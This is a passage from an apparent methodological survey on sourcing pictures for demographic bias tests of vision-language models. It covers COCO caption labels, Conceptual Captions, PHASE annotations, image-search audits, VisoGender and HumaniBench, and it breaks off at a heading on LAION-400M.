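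The auditors compared their labels with the 2017 ones. The caption rule had labelled 5,413 pictures. The auditors agreed with 66.3% of these labels and saw the opposite gender in only 1.4%, so when both methods chose a single gender, they agreed about 98% of the time. The auditors judged that the remaining 32.3% could not reliably be given a single gender label, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed people of different genders. The rule even more often missed pictures that should have had a label. The auditors could label 10,780 pictures, and the rule had labelled only 3,591 of these correctly.

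Some of the errors are avoidable. Tang and colleagues used a similar rule with more gendered words, but only on pictures that show one person. Three evaluators checked 200 pictures of each gender and confirmed 92% of the labels for women and 95% of those for men. Most of the errors were pictures in which the person's gender was hard to see. The audit's much lower figure is compatible with this, because the 2017 labels include pictures of several people. The restriction suits a test that needs one person per picture, but it rules out scenes such as a doctor with a patient.

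With longer lists of gendered words, more pictures can be labeled, but most still have no label. Of the 118,287 pictures in the 2017 training set, Smith and colleagues could label 30,541 as male (25.8%) and 11,781 as female (9.9%). Some of the remaining 64.2% are unlabeled only because a caption writer misspelled a word or used a gendered term that was not on the list. The auditors also tried a longer list and varied how many of the five captions had to contain a gendered word. Both changes helped, but every version was still inaccurate, incomplete or both.

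### When the caption writers guessed

Captions can also be wrong about the person. Bhargava (2019) collected examples in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*. In one picture, a motorcyclist does a wheelie and nothing visible shows the rider's gender. Three writers wrote "man" and two wrote "person", so the caption rule labels the picture as male. In another, a snowboarder is too small and too well covered for anyone to judge their gender. Two writers used a female word, two used a male word, and one wrote "snowboarder". In a third, a woman in a wetsuit carries a surfboard, and two of the five writers called her a man.

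Among pictures in the 2017 training set whose captions all describe one person, Bhargava found 615 in which at least one caption writer used a male word and at least one used a female word. The caption rule discards all of these, even when four writers agree and one does not. They include 77 pictures that four writers called female and 47 that four writers called male, although COCO has far more pictures of men. The rule therefore removes a larger share of the pictures of women, but too few to explain much of the imbalance.

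However, writers seem somewhat more likely to leave out a man's gender than a woman's. Where at least four of the five writers gave the same gender and the fifth did not contradict them, the fifth used a neutral word such as "person" for 39% of the men and 31% of the women.

Wang and colleagues argue that caption writers default to "man" when they cannot tell a person's gender. They selected COCO pictures in which gender is unlikely to be identifiable because the person is tiny or face-detection software found no face. Of those with a gender label, 77% were labelled male. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because roughly 72% of all pictures with a gender label are labelled male. Hair, build and clothes may also reveal gender when no face is detected. Bhargava's examples are better evidence that writers guess gender from the setting, although they do not show how often this happens.

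Guesses like these matter for a bias test even if they are rare. If writers call unidentifiable motorcyclists men, a model that makes the same assumption will score as correct.

### Searching the captions for race

Caption writers readily mention gender but hardly ever mention race. Bhargava found 8,070 pictures, each showing one person, for which all five writers gave the same gender.

The auditors searched the captions of the 2014 training set for terms such as "Asian", "Hispanic" and "African". They also searched for "white" and "black", then read those captions and excluded any in which the word did not refer to race. Caption writers used a racial term for 0.03% of people who appear to be white and 0.54% of people who appear to be Black. Nobody had labelled the people in the training set, so these rates assume it has the same mix of people as the validation set.

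Writers were thus about 18 times as likely to mention race for a Black person as for a white person. Of the captions that called someone white, 26.9% also mentioned a person of another race. The auditors conclude that writers treat white as the norm and mention race only when someone departs from it. The instruction to leave out unimportant details may have encouraged this, but it cannot explain why writers left out race so much more often for white people.

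Both rates are too low for a caption search to work. If any one caption has a 0.54% chance of mentioning race, the formula for five captions gives a 2.7% chance that at least one of a picture's captions does. A search would then find about 29 of the 1,096 pictures of darker-skinned people, and about six of the 226 pictures of darker-skinned women. These are rough estimates, since not everyone in the darker group appears to be Black.

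The few pictures that a search did find would also be unusual, because something in them prompted the caption writer to mention race. For white people, that was often the presence of someone who was not white. Comparing the two sets of results would therefore mean comparing different kinds of scene. The auditors also checked the training captions against a list of profane words and found 1,691 instances, including racial slurs.

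Anyone who wants to balance a COCO test by race or skin colour therefore needs people to look at the pictures, as the auditors' workers did.

### Different surroundings

People with lighter and darker skin also appear with different objects in COCO. The auditors found that sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes appear with lighter-skinned people more than 13 times as often as with darker-skinned people, a larger gap than the overall imbalance explains. Wang and colleagues found that beds and couches are associated with lighter skin, and motorcycles and buses with darker skin.

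Part of the reason may be where the photographs come from. Wang and colleagues looked up the locations of some of the pictures on Flickr. Among these, North America and Europe supplied 85.5% of the pictures of lighter-skinned people but only 58.2% of those of darker-skinned people, and many of the pictures from South Asia and Africa show people with darker skin. A test that compares skin colours in COCO therefore partly compares countries. If a model does worse on darker-skinned people, the cause could be an unfamiliar street or vehicle. Keeping only pictures from North America and Europe would reduce this problem, but if the same proportion holds for darker-skinned women, only about 130 of the 226 would remain.

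Averaged over the whole dataset, the difference in surroundings between skin-colour groups is fairly small. The auditors painted over the people in the pictures and trained a classifier to guess the skin-colour group from what was left. Its AUC was 55.4% (± 4.9 points), barely above chance. Meister and colleagues got a much stronger result for gender. Objects that appear more often with one group, such as toothbrushes, are in too few pictures to help a classifier much, but they could still distort a test about bathrooms or kitchens.

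The auditors then tried to remove the difference by matching. They paired each picture of a darker-skinned person with the picture of a lighter-skinned person in the most similar surroundings, and kept the closest 40% of the pairs. This left 876 pictures. When the people in them were painted over, a classifier could no longer tell the two groups apart.

The captions of these matched pictures still differed. Using only the presence or absence of 100 common words, with racial terms excluded, a classifier predicted the skin-colour group with an AUC of 61.8%. The auditors infer that writers describe similar scenes in different words depending on skin colour. But the words most predictive of darker-skinned people were "cat", "clock", "tennis", "umbrella" and "pizza", while "train" and "cake" predicted lighter-skinned people. Most of these words name things in the picture, so the matching probably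 left some differences in what the pictures show, and the result is only weak evidence that writers describe the people differently.

Matching also discarded most of the scarce pictures of darker-skinned people, keeping only 438 of 1,096. If it kept women at the same rate as men, about 90 of the 226 pictures of darker-skinned women remained. The largest possible set with equal numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned women and men would then shrink from 904 pictures to about 360.

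## Conceptual Captions: web pictures with the names removed

The people who captioned COCO's photographs did not know who was in them. Conceptual Captions started from more informative alt text, because website owners often know the person's name and include it. Google removed the names before releasing the dataset.

### From alt text to caption

*Conceptual Captions* (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018) describes an automatic process that used no human annotators. Software collected more than five billion pictures from about a billion English-language web pages and put them through three filters. The first filter, which used only the picture, kept JPEG files with both sides longer than 400 pixels and neither side more than twice as long as the other. It also dropped anything that set off a detector for pornography or profanity. This filter removed more than 65% of the candidates.

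The second filter used the alt text. It dropped text without a noun, a preposition or a determiner (such as "the"), text that repeated itself or consisted mostly of nouns, and strongly positive or negative text. It also dropped any text with a word that appears fewer than five times in English Wikipedia. About 3% of candidates passed. The third filter used an image classifier to give each picture labels, usually between 5 and 20, and dropped pairs in which no word of the text matched a label. This removed around 60% of the remaining pairs. In total, 0.2% of the original pairs passed all three filters.

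The software applied the Wikipedia rule while the names were still in the text, so it would have dropped pictures of people whose surnames are rare in English Wikipedia. This probably excluded more people from countries that English Wikipedia covers thinly, although Sharma and colleagues give no figures.

Most of the surviving texts contained names of people, places or organisations. The software looked up each name in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, and replaced it with the general term listed there. It also deleted dates, many references to places, and numbers or proper nouns that modified another noun. This step removed about 20% of the pairs because the remaining text was too short or no longer made sense. Finally, the software kept only captions in which every type of thing mentioned occurred more than 100 times, which was about 55% of them. Google's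 *Creating Conceptual Captions* lists "baguette", "ministry" and "funnel" among the types removed. The same rule would have removed pictures of people in rarely mentioned occupations.

Sharma and colleagues removed names because they wanted to train models to write captions, and a model can't learn most people's names from pictures. A model they trained on the original texts described a picture of the singer Jimmy Barnes performing in Sydney as Justin Bieber at the Billboard Music Awards. The shortened captions are mostly accurate. In a sample of 4,000, 90.3% were judged good by at least two of three human raters.

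### What a tester can no longer search for

An accurate caption can still be useless for finding a picture. One alt text named Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart, the film whose premiere they were attending, the festival, the town and the date. The caption in the dataset is "actors attend the premiere at festival", which doesn't indicate either person's gender. A tester who had the original alt text could have searched for either name, or looked both up and learned that the picture shows a man and a woman.

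Other examples lose more than the name. "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" became "actor on the red carpet", which also removed the title that marks her as a woman. In another example from Sharma and colleagues, a Pakistani worker clearing debris became "a worker". By the same rule, "a Nigerian doctor" would presumably become "a doctor". Nationality is a poor stand-in for perceived race, but it would have given annotators a starting point.

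Keeping the names would have only partly helped Ross and colleagues' name-based race tests. Names are most useful for famous people, because a tester can look them up, but a test built from them would contain many photos of red carpets and concerts. A model might also recognise the celebrities and respond to what it has learned about them. An unknown doctor's first name would usually have given a clue to gender and sometimes to ethnicity, and the released captions contain nothing to replace it.

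Conceptual Captions also has only one caption per picture, while COCO has five. A search for "doctor" will therefore miss a picture of a doctor if its one caption doesn't use that word.

*Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), Google's larger successor, restores some of the lost detail by keeping places, dates and nationalities in the texts of 12.4 million pictures. "Zanzibar" appears 1,138 times in its texts and never in the earlier dataset's. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues still replaced people's names with a placeholder, this time to protect privacy, which changed about a quarter of the texts. They also checked how words such as "black", "Asian" and "woman" were distributed in the captions and saw no large biases. That check covers only what the captions mention, so it cannot show who appears in the pictures.

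### Looking at the pictures

For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had people label the pictures, and called the labels PHASE (Perceived Human Annotations for Social Evaluation). A detection program first found people in the downloaded pictures and kept those whose surrounding rectangle covered more than 5,000 pixels, a minimum close to the one in the COCO audit. The team then removed drawings, false detections and rectangles containing several people. They covered the whole validation set and a random part of the training set, which gave 35,347 people in 18,889 pictures.

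Three crowdworkers labelled each person's age, gender, skin tone, ethnicity, emotion and activity. For the first four labels, they saw only a cutout of the person, so the surroundings would not influence them. Garcia and colleagues measured agreement on the training pictures with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

| Attribute | All three agreed | Kappa |
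|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Activity | 61.8% | 0.65 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 80.0% | 0.59 |
| Age | 48.8% | 0.44 |
| Ethnicity | 50.9% | 0.41 |
| Emotion | 46.5% | 0.37 |
| Skin tone, six steps | 27.1% | 0.24 |

The kappa for lighter and darker skin looks low given that all three annotators agreed on 80% of people. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high here because 79% of all the skin-tone labels were "lighter". Two annotators who chose at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time. Real pairs agreed about 87% of the time, which is roughly 60% of the way from 65% to 100%.

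A tester has reason to worry about the other 20%. If the same rate holds across the whole audit, the annotators were divided on about 7,000 people, more than the 5,572 in the darker group. In some of these cases an annotator will only have been unsure, but a different set of annotators could still noticeably change who is in the darker group.

Garcia and colleagues assigned each person the label that most annotators chose. By these labels, 63.6% of the people were men and 35.1% were women, 79.7% had lighter skin and 15.7% had darker skin, and 62.5% were White. The researchers labelled 13,651 people as White men but only 823 as Black women, a ratio of almost 17 to 1.

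Majority voting makes some groups look smaller than they do in the annotators' individual labels. "Middle Eastern" made up 5.2% of ethnicity labels, but only 1.1% of people received it from at least two annotators. For "Latino", the share fell from 8.3% to 3.7%, while for "White" it rose from 59.8% to 62.5%. A cell for Middle Eastern people would be small partly because annotators disagree about who belongs in it. Searching for more pictures would help, but it would also mean discarding most of the people any annotator labelled Middle Eastern.

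The full dataset could contain more than the 823 in the annotated sample, because Garcia and colleagues annotated only about one in 29 of the training pictures in which the program had found people. If that part is typical, the training pictures they downloaded contain about 18,000 people whom annotators would label as Black women. COCO's 2014 training and validation sets together probably hold only about 690 pictures of darker-skinned women. Conceptual Captions may well contain the pictures, but its captions rarely identify them, and annotators would have to label about 43 people to find each Black woman.

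Few of these people would suit a test about occupations. Annotators chose "work" as the activity for only 1,433 people, or 4%. At that rate, about 33 of the 823 Black women would be labelled "work", which is fewer than two per occupation if a test covered 20 occupations. The number of people with a recognisable occupation is probably higher, because annotators may have labelled a doctor posing for a portrait as "posing".

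### Posing women and sporting men

Women and men also do different things in these pictures. Annotators labelled 42.8% of the women as posing, against 21% of the men, and 5.1% of the women as doing sport, against 26.9% of the men. Women more often looked happy, and men more often looked neutral. A test set with equal numbers of randomly chosen men and women would therefore partly compare people posing with people doing sport. A tester could also balance the activities, but the sample has only about 630 women doing sport, compared with about 6,000 men.

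Backgrounds and captions can have a large effect on a bias test, as an experiment with CLIP shows. Garcia and colleagues had CLIP rank all the validation captions by how well they fitted each validation picture. The correct caption was in the top ten for 63.1% of pictures of men and 59.1% of pictures of women. When they covered the people with black rectangles, the scores fell to 30.6% and 20.0%, so the gap grew from 4 points to more than 10. With the people hidden, the backgrounds and captions of the men's pictures must have been easier to match, perhaps because so many of those pictures show sport. The original 4-point gap is therefore weak evidence that CLIP is worse at recognising women.

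Sport may also explain why the captions misrepresent the gender balance. Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, took gender labels from the validation captions and counted 945 female pictures, 901 male and 1,095 neutral. But by Garcia and colleagues' labels, 1,950 validation pictures showed only men and 1,617 only women. About 90% of the people doing sport in the audit are men, and the name-replacement step turns a footballer's name into "football player", a gender-neutral term. Cabello and colleagues also left "actor" off their list of gendered words because people use it for women too.

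### Is it more unbalanced than COCO?

Garcia and colleagues conclude that Conceptual Captions is more unbalanced than COCO in both gender and skin tone. They compare the percentage-point gaps between the groups' shares. If the groups are compared by ratio instead, COCO is more unbalanced.

| | Gender, COCO | Gender, Conceptual Captions | Skin tone, COCO | Skin tone, Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
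| Larger group (men; lighter) | 47.4% | 63.6% | 61.0% | 79.7% |
| Smaller group (women; darker) | 23.7% | 35.1% | 8.1% | 15.7% |
| No label | 28.9% | 1.3% | 30.9% | 4.5% |
| Gap, all people | 23.7 points | 28.5 points | 52.9 points | 64.0 points |
| Gap, labelled people only | 33 points | 29 points | 77 points | 67 points |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.1 |

The two measures disagree because the COCO audit, *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, left far more people without a label. Write L for the share of people with a label and r for the ratio between the groups. Then

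gap = L × (r − 1) / (r + 1)

Leaving people unlabelled lowers L and shrinks the gap, even if the groups are just as unequal. COCO's annotators were unsure about the gender of 26.6% of people, many of them probably small or partly hidden. Garcia and colleagues' detection program may have missed such people, so nobody would have had to label them. If we exclude unlabelled people from both datasets, COCO also has the larger gap.

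The detection program also found darker-skinned people less reliably. When Garcia and colleagues ran it on COCO, it detected 49% of the darker-skinned people and 55% of the lighter-skinned ones. If its detection rates differed by the same proportion on Conceptual Captions, the true ratio of lighter-skinned to darker-skinned people there is about 4.5 to 1, even further below COCO's.

Someone building a balanced test needs to know the ratio between the two groups and the smaller group's share. The gap between the groups is of little use. If the larger group is r times the size of the smaller, balancing them keeps 2/(1 + r) of the labelled people. For skin tone, that is 33% in Conceptual Captions and 23% in COCO. The smaller group's share determines how many people annotators must look at. To find 1,000 darker-skinned people, they would have to look at about 6,300 people in Conceptual Captions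 and 12,300 in COCO.

The ratio also depends on which pictures the test can use. The whole audit has 16,245 pictures with at least one lighter-skinned person and 3,838 with at least one darker-skinned person, a ratio of 4.2 to 1. For their own tests, Garcia and colleagues used only pictures in which everybody had the same label. In the validation set, that left 3,166 lighter pictures and 318 darker ones, or 10 to 1. COCO's ratio of 9.2 to 1 by picture labels each picture by the largest person in it, so the two figures are not comparable. Conceptual Captions is therefore less unbalanced than COCO when counted by person, but may not be when counted by pictures that suit a particular test.

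### Missing pictures

Google released Conceptual Captions as a list of captions and web addresses, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original websites. Some are no longer available. Garcia and colleagues obtained 2,099,769 of the 3,318,333 training pictures, or 63%.

Dead links probably do not explain all of that loss. Garcia and colleagues obtained 85% of the validation pictures, and links in the two sets should die at about the same rate. Others obtained more of the training set at around the same time. *ProtoCLIP* (2022) reports 2,643,718 training pictures, or 80%, and a revised version of *DialogCC* (2022) reports 2,783,547, or 84%, downloaded in March 2023. Some of Garcia and colleagues' downloads may have failed for temporary reasons. More recently, *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) reports about 1.7 million,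 roughly half the original set, and attributes the loss to dead links.

*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) points out that each research group ends up with a different version of a dataset like Conceptual Captions. Even the term "validation split" is ambiguous, because Sharma and colleagues' paper describes one with 28,355 pairs, but the one Google now distributes has 15,840.

Losses like these matter much more for a balanced test than for training. A developer who loses half of three million pictures still has plenty to train on. But suppose a tester publishes links to a balanced set of 800 pictures, with ten in each of 80 cells, and half the links, chosen at random, stop working. A second tester will find about 400 pictures, spread unevenly across the cells. The smallest cell will most likely have one or two pictures left, so cutting every cell to that size would leave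 a set of only 80 or 160. There is also a 7% chance that some cell is empty, which would make a balanced set impossible. The second tester could avoid these problems by using all 400 pictures, but that would be a different test, and a change in the score could come from either the model or the missing pictures, with no way to tell which.

The losses may also not be random. If pictures of some groups disappear faster than pictures of others, the balance of an old test will change even when its list of links stays the same. Newer and larger web datasets have the same weakness. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, DataComp CommonPool, whose makers also released its 12.8 billion pictures as a table of links.

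*ProtoCLIP* proposes that researchers all use 2.5 million training pictures, to make their results easier to compare. Their training sets would be the same size but have different contents, because two groups that each draw 2.5 million pictures at random will get different ones. Sharing a stored copy gives everyone the same pictures. A bias test is small enough to store easily, but a tester needs the right to share the files, and a stored copy also preserves pictures that their owners have since taken down.

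## Image search as a source of test pictures

Annotators would have to look at about 43 people in Conceptual Captions to find each Black woman. A tester can instead type "Black woman doctor" into a search engine and get matching pictures directly. The engine draws on billions of pictures and the text of the pages they appear on, which is how Ross and colleagues could fill all thirteen of their tests from Google Images.

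A tester can use a neutral query that names only the role, such as "doctor", or an explicit query that also names the group, such as "woman doctor". The choice affects how many pictures of each group the tester gets and what those pictures look like.

### What neutral queries return

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, compared the gender balance in Google's image results with US labour statistics. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 pictures for each of 96 occupations, and three crowdworkers labelled each picture by gender. They had to drop more than half of the occupations, mostly because the pictures were unsuitable, which left 45 for the comparison.

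Women were somewhat under-represented in the search results. For an occupation that is half women, Kay and colleagues expect women in about 45% of the pictures, though the odds ratio they report (0.77) works out at 43.5%. They also found weaker evidence (p = 0.06) that the results exaggerate stereotypes, so that an occupation with mostly men has an even higher share of men in its pictures. The two effects add up in male-dominated occupations and roughly cancel out in female-dominated ones.

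Some individual occupations were much further off. *Fairness in Image Search* (Dash, 2023) repeats two examples: women made up 25% of the pictures of authors but 56% of actual authors, and 64% of the pictures of telemarketers but half of actual telemarketers. Dash took these figures from *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a University of Washington press release about the study by Kay and colleagues. A note in the release dates the search percentages to July 2013, so they were ten years old when Dash quoted them.

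Kay and colleagues also tested whether search results change what people believe. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation. Two weeks later they saw a set of results with an altered gender balance and estimated again. On average, the pictures had a weight of about 7% in the second estimate, so going from two women in eight pictures to six would raise the estimate by about 3.5 percentage points. Participants answered immediately after looking, so the effect may not last.

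In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger audit. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google image results for each of 3,495 social categories, including occupations and roles such as "neighbour". Three coders judged the gender of each face. Each category's score runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), so a score of s means that a fraction (1 + s)/2 of the faces are men's.

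For the 685 occupations with matching US labour statistics, the average score was 0.15 in the pictures and 0.08 in the workforce. With every occupation weighted equally, this means 57.5% men in the pictures and 54% in the workforce. The pictures therefore exaggerate an existing imbalance by about 3.5 percentage points.

Guilbeault and colleagues also compared the pictures with text, using word embeddings built from Google News. Across 2,986 categories, the average male bias was 0.14 in pictures and 0.03 in text. The text scale runs from the most female category to the most male, so a zero does not mean equal numbers of women and men. Guilbeault and colleagues report that other ways of rescaling give the same result, but the size of the difference is harder to interpret than its direction. They point out that a photograph of a doctor usually shows gender, which a sentence can leave open. A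 tester who uses text about an occupation to estimate the gender balance of its pictures may therefore expect too much balance.

The percentage of women in image search results depends on the source as well as the occupation. Singh, Chayko and colleagues (2020), in *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?*, used Bing to search for four occupations, first without restriction and then limited to one website at a time. They took up to 100 portrait photographs from each search and repeated the searches a year later. The table gives the percentage of women in 2018 and 2019.

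| | US workforce | Bing | Twitter | New York Times | Wikipedia | Shutterstock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 79.5, 78.5 | 74, 80 | 71, 68 | 50, 41 | 22, 27 | 74, 74 |
| Nurse | 89.9, 88.6 | 87, 94 | 83, 83 | 51, 64 | 71, 71 | 100, 97 |
| Computer programmer | 21.2, 21.2 | 31, 48 | 8, 18 | 19.2, 10.6 | 9, 10 | 34, 34 |
| Civil engineer | 14.4, 14.8 | 13, 16 | 10, 19 | 47.6, 30.6 | 2, 3 | 28, 26 |

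Bing's top 100 image results for nurses in 2018 included 13 men, enough for a balanced set of 26 pictures. A year later they included six men, enough for a set of 12. The stock photo library Shutterstock returned no male nurses in 2018.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Software judged the gender of the person nearest the centre of each picture, and Guilbeault and colleagues found that the shortage of women in their own data looked worse when software labelled the pictures. The New York Times figures also rest on fewer than 100 pictures, since 47.6% of 100 is not a whole number.

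### When the query becomes the label

Naming the demographic group in the search query avoids most of the shortage, because the tester can ask for 50 pictures of women and 50 of men. The query also labels every picture, and Ross and colleagues relied on such labels without having crowdworkers check them.

The labels are good for very simple queries. Singh, Chayko and colleagues searched for "woman" and "man" on each site to estimate their error. Averaged over the two years, 99.5% of Bing's pictures for "woman" showed women, as did 91% of Wikipedia's. For "man", the share of women was 0.5% on Bing and 3.5% on Wikipedia. Some of these errors may come from the gender software rather than the search engine.

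The effect of such errors on a bias test is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share e₁ of the pictures labelled as women show men, and a share e₂ of those labelled as men show women. If the mislabelled people are otherwise typical of their group, then

measured gap = (1 − e₁ − e₂) × true gap

With Wikipedia's rates of mislabelling, a true gap of 20 points between women and men would appear as 17.5, making a model look fairer than it is.

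Adding an occupation to a query makes it harder to match. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated their searches with "female" or "male" in front of each category and collected another 491,169 pictures, but men were still over-represented. This would not have happened if the "female" queries had returned only women and the "male" queries the same number of men. A tester therefore has to count the women and men in the results, even after asking for equal numbers of each.

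Search results can also fail to show the intended occupation. Kay and colleagues dropped "dishwasher" because most of the pictures showed machines, and "baker" partly because many showed people with the surname Baker. A test built automatically from the query "female baker" could include women who have never worked in a bakery. Such pictures weaken any link between occupation and gender that the test is meant to detect.

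The crowdworkers reached a majority on gender for only 64% of the firefighter pictures, largely because many showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some workers labelled "male". COCO's caption writers made similar guesses about motorcyclists. A search for "male firefighter" could return the firefighter silhouettes with a gender label that nothing in the picture supports.

### Equal numbers, different pictures

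Even when every label is right, the pictures of women and men may differ in ways that affect the score. Kay and colleagues noticed that many of the women shown as construction workers in their results were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly did not do the job. They then had crowdworkers rate the top eight pictures of women and of men in each occupation on adjectives such as "professional", "competent" and "provocative".

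Raters scored pictures of people in the majority gender for an occupation higher on "professional", "competent" and "trustworthy" and lower on "inappropriate" and "provocative". Kay and colleagues suggest that the raters may have been biased against people in unexpected jobs, or that the pictures may really have been worse. Their study cannot separate these explanations, but the second is the more serious problem for a bias test. If a model gives a low match score to "a construction worker" and a picture of a woman in a hard hat and a bikini, the bikini may have lowered the score, rather than her gender.

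Those pictures came from neutral queries. Queries that specify gender may make the difference larger, because they favour pages that mention gender, and people tend to mention it when they find it unusual. "Female construction worker" probably returns more pictures from campaigns, news features and stock photography about women in construction than from ordinary building sites. A tester who searches for "construction worker" to find men and "female construction worker" to find women adds this difference to the test. Specifying gender in both queries is better, although few people would caption an ordinary photograph "male construction worker" either.

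On race, Dash recounts that in 2016 a Google search for "three white teenagers" returned cheerful young people holding sports equipment, while "three black teenagers" returned police mug shots. Google responded that its results reflect what is online and how often it appears. A tester who took 50 pictures from each search would have had equal numbers for the two groups, but the test would have been useless because any model that recognises a mug shot would have treated them differently.

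Image search also returns the kind of posed pictures that COCO's makers used Flickr to avoid. A model may do better on a stock photograph of a doctor with a white coat and a stethoscope than on an ordinary photograph of a hospital ward. The same stock pictures may also have been in its training data, with titles such as "smiling female doctor", in which case the test partly measures memorization.

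Choosing pictures by hand can introduce a further bias. Kay and colleagues asked people to pick one of eight search results to illustrate an occupation in a business presentation. Participants tended to pick someone of the majority gender, even after the analysis allowed for how professional or attractive each picture looked. A tester who chooses pictures of women and men separately avoids this effect, but the same habit could still skew the choice on attributes the tester isn't balancing, such as age or skin colour.

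### Repeating a search

Dash notes that search algorithms change constantly, so a second tester who types the same query may get different pictures. Search engines also tailor results to the user's history and location. Guilbeault and colleagues limited this by using new Google accounts and searching from servers in New York. They then repeated the searches from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto, and their main findings held. Averages over thousands of categories therefore seem reliable across locations, but the pictures for any one query could still have differed between cities.

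Between the two years, women rose from 31% to 48% of the computer programmers in Bing's results, while their share of the actual workforce stayed at 21.2%. If the results were random samples of 100, a difference of more than about 13 points would be unlikely to come from chance. But the table contains twenty such comparisons, so about one would pass that threshold by chance. The cause hardly matters to a tester, because a test set rebuilt in 2019 would have differed from the original either way. Shutterstock's results were steadier, with no change above three points.

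It is harder to tell whether image search has become more balanced over time. Kay and colleagues' 2013 searches and Guilbeault and colleagues' 2020 searches both overrepresent men by a few percentage points. But Kay and colleagues estimated this for an occupation that is half women, while Guilbeault and colleagues averaged it over hundreds of occupations, so comparing the two figures doesn't show a change over time. Dash charted Google's results for "nurse" and "computer programmer" in June 2021, but used only the top ten pictures, so replacing one person changes the share by ten percentage points. A tester can't determine from any of these audits what Google returns in 2026.

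Storing the pictures would make a test repeatable. But photographers, agencies and websites own most of them, and finding a picture through a search engine does not give anyone the right to republish it.

### Filling VisoGender's cells

Hall and colleagues built VisoGender from web pictures found with gendered queries. Of its 690 pictures, 460 show a worker with a second person, such as a doctor with a patient. These are much harder to find than pictures of one person because the query has to name two genders and two roles, and the search engine has to match each gender to the right person. An engine that only matched the words could return a male plumber with a female client for the query "female plumber with male client". The right pictures must also exist on the web, and Hall and colleagues had to leave out plumbers because they could not find enough pictures of a female plumber with a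 male client.

Someone also has to decide which of the two people in a picture is the worker. Kay and colleagues avoided this by dropping "hairdresser", because too many of its pictures also showed a client. They chose not to ask crowdworkers who the hairdresser was, because the answers might depend on who they thought could be a hairdresser. The same risk applies to VisoGender. Tools and uniforms often show who the worker is, but if an annotator relies on gender when a picture is unclear, the answers labelled correct will reflect the stereotype being tested. Keeping only pictures with obvious tools or uniforms reduces the risk but makes the test more staged.

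With only five pictures per cell, each picture changes a model's accuracy in that cell by 20 points. Pooling all 23 occupations gives 115 pictures for each of the four gender pairings in the two-person scenes. If accuracy is near 50%, a difference of less than about 13 points between two pairings could still be due to chance. Comparing all the female workers in two-person pictures with all the male ones gives 230 pictures on each side and lowers that threshold to about 9 points. CLIP's gap on these pictures is 27 points, so the benchmark can detect a large overall bias, but it can't reliably identify which occupations cause it.

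Hall and colleagues distribute links instead of the pictures themselves, which avoids republishing other people's photographs. But the owners can delete a picture or change its licence, and the benchmark's small cells make it vulnerable to such losses. If one link in ten stopped working at random, about 621 of the 690 pictures would remain. With 138 cells of five, however, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one cell would be left with two pictures or fewer. Cutting every cell to two would leave a balanced set of 276 pictures, 60% fewer than the original 690.

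### HumaniBench and the news

Raza, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) built a more recent benchmark, *HumaniBench*, from the lead pictures of news articles that appeared in Google News feeds between April and September 2024. They removed poor pictures and near-duplicates, which left about 1,500, and made about 32,000 test items from these for chat-style models. Most of the items are questions about a picture. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted captions, labels and questions, and a team of ten experts corrected or rejected them.

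News photographs are less staged than stock pictures, and each comes with a headline and a date. But like a neutral query, this way of collecting pictures does not specify a particular group in a particular role, so the pictures show whoever was in the news. Raza and colleagues thinned out over-represented topics so that politics or sport would not dominate, but this does not balance the groups of people within each topic.

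Annotators labelled the visible people by perceived age, gender, race or ethnicity, occupation and sport. Two genders, seven named racial or ethnic groups and eight named occupations make 112 combinations. Even if the news covered every combination equally, 1,500 pictures with one person each would supply only about 13 pictures per combination. The occupation labels are also broad. "Healthcare worker" includes doctors and nurses, so a tester who wanted to compare those two would have to label the pictures again.

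The 32,000 items do not make up for the small number of pictures. There are about 21 items per picture, and a model that misreads a picture will probably get several of them wrong together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of items by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per picture and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same picture. If ρ were 0.3, the divisor would be 7, and the 32,000 items would carry about as much information as 4,600 independent ones.

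In the published fairness results, accuracy on the scene-understanding task, averaged over fifteen models, was 66.9% for age, 60.9% for gender and 59.8% for race. Raza and colleagues conclude that race is the hardest attribute for these models. Each figure is the accuracy on one kind of question, such as how old someone is or what ethnic background they appear to have. The figures don't separate results for Black and white people, or for women and men, so they can't show whether a model treats any group worse than another.

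The accuracy score also counts "Uncertain" as a wrong answer, although models are instructed to give it when the evidence is weak. Part of the low score for race may come from models that answer "Uncertain" instead of guessing someone's ethnicity from a photograph. One sample answer from Raza and colleagues treats a football uniform as evidence that an athlete is of African descent. A model that has learned this spurious correlation between sport and race could score higher by using it.

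Raza and colleagues rely on research exceptions in Canadian and American copyright law to use the photographs, and they release the benchmark under a licence that allows sharing. The news outlets and agencies presumably still own the copyright in the photographs. A tester in another country, or at a company, would have to check whether similar exceptions apply before sharing them.

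## LAION-400M and later web corpora: whether size solves the shortage

A tester might reasonably expect the shortages in COCO and Conceptual Captions to disappear in the larger datasets that developers now use to train vision-language models. A group that appears in 1% of *HumaniBench*'s 1,500 news photographs would supply 15 pictures, while a group that makes up 1% of the people in a dataset showing 200 million would include two million people.

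### What hundreds of millions of pictures supply

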